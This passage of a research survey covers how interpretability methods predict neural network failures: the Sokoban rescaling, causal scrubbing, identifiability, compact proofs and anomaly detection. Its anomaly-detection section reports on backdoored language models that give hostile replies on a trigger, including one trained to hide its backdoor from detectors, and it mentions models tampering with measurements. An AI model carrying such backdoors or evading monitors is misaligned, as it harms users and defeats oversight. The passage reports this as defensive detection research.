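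Long corridors provide a cleaner test. In a simple zigzag level, the agent succeeded on boards of up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. In another level, where it had to abandon a dead end, it succeeded at 20×20 but failed at 30×30 and 40×40. The agent fails because the signal for a route in its activations weakens as the route gets longer. On the 40×40 board, the signal disappeared after 10 to 15 squares. More thinking steps do not help if the signal fades before the two ends of the route meet.

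Taufeeque and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the weights that update the stored state by a constant, without further training. The agent then solved the 40×40 level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop on a 40×40 board at 1.4. With 1.2, the agent also solved zigzag levels of up to 25×25.

A simple calculation illustrates why the factor has to be chosen carefully. Suppose that a signal keeps 80% of its strength each time it moves one square:

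| Factor | Strength kept per square | After 10 squares | After 40 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 3.1 | 93 |

The real network limits the size of its signals, so they would not reach 93. But if signals grow as they travel, weak stray ones can become as strong as those that mark a real route. This would fit the results at 1.4, where activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically and the network could not abandon a wrong path.

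The unmodified agent therefore has a partial algorithm. It extends, compares and prunes routes in the same way everywhere on the board, but only over limited distances. Training did little to reward planning over longer distances, because boxes and targets on a 10×10 board are never very far apart. If the network had instead memorised separate patterns from small boards, multiplying its weights by a constant would probably not produce a correct route on a board 16 times the size.

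The adjustment does not make the procedure exact. Signals still fade on much larger boards, and a higher scaling factor brings back the loops. Scaling only the weights of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the weights that update the stored state, so the network's range depends on more than the connections in the simplified account.

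## Checking an account of the mechanism and using it to predict failures

Taufeeque and colleagues understood the Sokoban agent well enough to explain why it failed in long corridors and to fix this by rescaling its weights. Few accounts of a network's mechanism have passed a test this demanding. Anyone who wants to use an account to predict how a network will behave in out-of-distribution states needs to know which tests the account passed, and whether a different account would have passed them too.

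### Swapping activations in a small example

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a network that receives three whole numbers and should answer "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. Suppose a researcher thinks that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The researcher also thinks that a fourth part, C, has no effect on the answer.

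Geiger and colleagues developed a test called an **interchange intervention**, which is activation patching with a prediction attached. It checks their equation for matching a network with an algorithm, one swap at a time:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 7). Neither of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so it answers "no".
2. Run it on (8, 0, 4) and store the activation of A, which should now mean "the first number is greater than 3".
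3. Run it on (1, 2, 7) again, but with the stored activation in A.
4. Make the same change in the proposed algorithm. A is now "yes" and B is still "no", so the algorithm answers "yes".
5. Compare the two answers. The swap counts as a match if the network also answers "yes".

With N possible inputs there are N² ordered pairs to swap between, and the score for A is:

interchange intervention accuracy = number of matching pairs / N²

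**Causal scrubbing** makes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, and it makes as many as possible at once. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "yes". The procedure first picks another input at random for which D should also be "yes", such as (1, 9, 2). It then picks a separate input for each earlier part:

| Part | What the new input must have in common with (1, 9, 2) | Example |
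|---|---|---|
| A | First number not greater than 3 | (2, 8, 5) |
| B | Second number greater than 3 | (0, 4, 6) |
| C | Nothing | (6, 1, 1) |

The procedure also randomises the numbers that each part supposedly ignores, such as the second and third numbers that reach A. The network then computes its answer from this mixture. If the account is right, the answer is still "yes". If C did matter, its random input would often change the answer, and the network's score would fall.

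Both methods can test only the accounts that researchers think of. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone who tests the wrong accounts may miss the actual structure.

### How to read a score

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a transformer with three layers that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets. On the proposed account, one attention head checks that the nesting depth is never negative. Two others check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. The researchers measured how much of the network's performance survived:

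performance recovered = (L<sub>shuffled</sub> − L<sub>scrubbed</sub>) / (L<sub>shuffled</sub> − L<sub>network</sub>)

L is the average error, and "shuffled" means that the right answers are assigned to the strings at random. An early version of the account left out the check on the first bracket and recovered 88%. Adding this check raised that to 93%. A reader could not tell from the 88% alone that a whole check was missing, because most strings that pass the count also start with an opening bracket.

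A more detailed version, which also described how the heads get their information, recovered 72%. The scrubbed network classified 82% of strings correctly, but this is only 8 percentage points better than a program that always answered "unbalanced", because 74% of the strings were unbalanced.

Redwood Research also describes how an incomplete account can score too well. A network may have a heuristic that works only on some inputs and other components that suppress it on the rest. On inputs where the heuristic works, the suppressing components only hurt performance. An account that leaves them out will look accurate on those inputs and exaggerate how much the heuristic contributes. Something similar may happen in the bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained, if those networks suppress a leftover rule only on familiar strings.

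### Several accounts that pass the same tests

An account can score perfectly without being the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation **identifiable**, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria. They tested whether explanations were identifiable in networks small enough to try every possibility.

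Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In the first of two searches, they listed the possible circuits and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its neurons with logical operations, such as "and" or "or", that fitted every activation. They found 536 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

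The second search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. It found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations.

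These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues list all the matches for one network, where four formulas for XOR fit. Two of them are:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

These matches use the same two neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high value stands for "A and B" or for its opposite, so most people would call them one procedure written in two ways. Other matches arise because two neurons hold the same information, so either can fill the same role.

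The researchers found the same problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They could not search the earlier layers, but if the full network has any valid circuit, it has at least that many. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

They leave open whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations that work equally well. XOR has four inputs, and all the explanations agree on them, so choosing the wrong one would not lead to a wrong prediction. It can when two explanations agree on every input tested but disagree on others.

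### Why familiar inputs are not enough

In the example with three numbers, suppose that A really checks whether the first number is greater than 4, rather than greater than 3. The two rules differ only when the first number is 4. If no test input starts with 4, both rules sort the inputs into the same two groups, so every interchange intervention and every round of causal scrubbing gives the same result for either rule. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

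Rare inputs are nearly as bad as missing ones. If an account gives a different answer from the network on a share ε of the test inputs, and a certain kind of input makes up a share q of them, then:

disagreement on that kind of input ≤ ε / q

Suppose an account matches the network on 99% of inputs, so that ε is 1%. For a kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the test, the limit on the share of disagreement is 1% / 0.1% = 10. This is above 1, so the account could be wrong about every one of these inputs. To guarantee at most 10% disagreement on them, the account would have to match the network on 99.99% of all inputs. David Wu estimates that the large rings that defeat KataGo are even rarer.

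A better test is to search for the inputs on which an account does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this for three published circuits in language models, looking for inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. As with the adversaries in Go, such a search can refute an account, but failing to find a counterexample proves little.

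### Turning a mechanism into a guarantee

A mathematical proof would cover all valid inputs, including those nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network reduces the computation such a proof needs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

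The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the list 12, 11, 10, 7, the numbers therefore get about 73%, 21%, 6% and 0.2% of the attention, and 12 gets the highest score.

This account also shows where to look for errors. Copying works reliably only for numbers above about 6, so the network may go wrong when all four numbers in a list are smaller. Only about one list in 8,000 is like this, so an ordinary test might contain few or none.

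To get a guarantee, Gross and colleagues calculated a number b that the accuracy cannot fall below. They did so by assuming that every part of the network their account leaves unexplained takes its worst possible value. They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use the account to different degrees. The table shows four of them:

| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
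|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's paths separately and check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Replace some of the weights with simple approximations and limit the error crudely | 4 million | 0.0003% |

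The second proof uses the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original list. The proof therefore needs about four million times less computation than checking every possible list, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

The proofs that needed less computation gave tighter guarantees for networks that fitted the account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade accounts found by other methods.

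A network with a guaranteed average accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on every list of a particular kind, as long as that kind makes up less than 4.7% of all lists. The guarantee assumes that all lists are equally likely, although the same method can handle other distributions.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". Every approximation leaves a small error with no recognisable pattern. These errors mostly cancel out in practice, but unless we know why, we have to assume in a proof that they all add up in the same harmful direction. For example, 100 errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated three of the weight tables in their one-layer network, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude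 larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Brute force also quickly becomes infeasible, since lists of ten numbers would already give about 10¹⁸ cases to check.

One response is to accept an estimate instead of certainty. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a hypothetical procedure that estimates a quantity from whatever arguments it is given and treats the remaining parts as independent. One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no other information, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Each digit that someone works out improves the guess, until it reaches the true value of 78. For a network, such a procedure could treat unexplained errors as cancelling until someone shows that they don't. But nobody has found a general procedure of this kind, and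 its estimates could be badly wrong on inputs where the errors reinforce each other.

### Flagging answers reached in an unusual way

A less ambitious aim, called **mechanistic anomaly detection**, is to notice when a network is not working in its usual way, without explaining what it does instead. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates it with a program that accepts three numbers a, b and c if max(a, b) = max(b, c). The program usually accepts because b is the largest, as in (2, 9, 5). Very rarely, it accepts because a and c are equal, as in (7, 3, 7). A good detector would flag the second case even though the output is the same.

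Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models that switch to a heuristic. They trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as "Bob". They trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could separate the two groups on hard questions with new names.

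A typical detector measures how far an input's activations x lie from those of the trusted examples:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ describes how they vary, so a shift counts for more in a direction in which they vary little. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had used the same measure on the original versions of these models.

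The score is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob-type example as more unusual than a random Alice-type one, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages over all the detectors included:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Population of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic and unevenly on other tasks, and none worked for every task and model. Llama had learned the faulty rules for both city populations and sentiment, so the low scores there are failures of the detectors.

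Some of the successes are also doubtful. In modular addition, the detectors scored 0.88 on average even though Mistral had barely learned to answer differently for the two groups. They were probably responding to something else about the prompts, such as the type of name. Adding more names made most of the tasks harder, which supports this explanation.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that does better on a related problem. The method makes many small random changes to a network's weights. After each change, it measures the error on trusted examples and on the input being checked, using the network's original answer as the target. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their errors should rise and fall together, so a low correlation with all the trusted examples suggests that the input relies on a different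 mechanism.

They tested the method on **backdoors**, behaviours that someone has trained a network to show only when the input contains a certain trigger. One language model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on this model, compared with 0.76 for the best of four methods based on activations. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such methods, it scored 1.00 against 0.91. It was much less effective on image models with only 0.1% of their training data poisoned, though it still scored slightly higher than the other methods. It also takes more computation and needs a set of examples on which the network is known to work normally.

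That last requirement limits what anomaly detection can do about ordinary heuristics. In a backdoored network, the harmful mechanism is separate from the normal one. But a network that only counts brackets wrongly accepts "))((" by the same mechanism it uses to correctly accept "(())". Preliminary results from Keenan and colleagues suggest that their method can also recognise unfamiliar images. That would help by flagging inputs that are unlike the trusted ones, even if the network handles them as usual.

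According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), progress depends mainly on better ways to divide a network into separate mechanisms. Detailed descriptions of those mechanisms may not be necessary.

### Predictions made before the failure

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. They first identified internal variables that cause the model's answers on familiar inputs, then used these variables in two prediction methods. One checks whether the model computes the key variables on the new input, and the other predicts correctness from the variables' values. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions.

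Both methods worked well on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar ones, they did better than methods that ignored whether a feature had any causal role. This is the most direct evidence that knowing a mechanism helps to predict errors outside the training distribution. But both methods need the model's activations on each input, so they can be used to flag a particular answer as suspect but not to list in advance where the model will fail.

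Some results from smaller networks let researchers identify which inputs a network will fail on without first observing the failures. Examples are the capacity limit that Ye and colleagues proved for graph networks and the reachability formula that He and colleagues recovered.

Most of the other accounts explain failures that were already known. Wu proposed double-counted liberties as an explanation only after the adversary had beaten KataGo, and Beckmann and colleagues examined the taxi networks after others had reported the networks' errors. *Failure by Interference* starts from known mistakes that language models make with brackets. It finds that some components support the right answer on a wide range of inputs, while less reliable components support wrong answers and sometimes outweigh the reliable ones.

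Researchers can still test an explanation that was proposed after the failure was found. *Failure by Interference* strengthened the reliable components, and performance improved greatly, as its explanation implies. Wu tested an explanation in the same way with edited Go boards. Such tests support a claim about what caused a known error, but they don't show that researchers could have used the explanation to find the next one. For example, KataGo still lost to the "gift" attack after its developers knew about the rings.

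### Whether heuristics make a network untrustworthy

One view is that a network built from heuristics will fail unpredictably, because nobody can work out in advance how thousands of rules will combine. A list of the arithmetic rules in Llama3-8B, for example, would not be enough to predict its errors, which depend partly on how strongly each rule acts. Networks with the same training can also fail in different ways, as Li and colleagues found with brackets, so studying one may teach us little about another.

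Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, wrote in a later review that he did not expect research on networks' internals to produce very faithful explanations of anything but toy models, and that he thought nobody had ever produced one. He thought researchers should judge their methods by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements.

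The opposing argument is that an exact algorithm is often impractical, as in chess, so the realistic choice is between heuristics that people understand and heuristics that they don't. When people understand a heuristic, they may be able to predict where it will fail. For example, if a language model estimates carries when it adds, it is more likely to get sums close to a carry threshold wrong, and a user can do those with a calculator.

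A sound procedure inside a network doesn't guarantee good answers either. The taxi network trained on random walks could lose track of its position even though its map was accurate, and Leela's later layers sometimes override the result of its look-ahead.

Much of this disagreement is about which heuristics count as understood. The limits are clearest in networks where researchers already had the reference algorithm and could compare it with the network's method. Where exact methods are feasible, careful training can also avoid the heuristic, as Ye and colleagues did by keeping the training graphs within the network's capacity. It also matters whether the limit can be recognised from the input, as it can when a sum such as 4,444 + 5,556 lies at a carry threshold. Detecting that a sum gets too little support from the right neurons requires access to the model's activations.

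Finally, knowing a network's limits protects users only if they can avoid them. Someone adding numbers can switch to a calculator, but a Go program has to respond to whatever its opponent plays.
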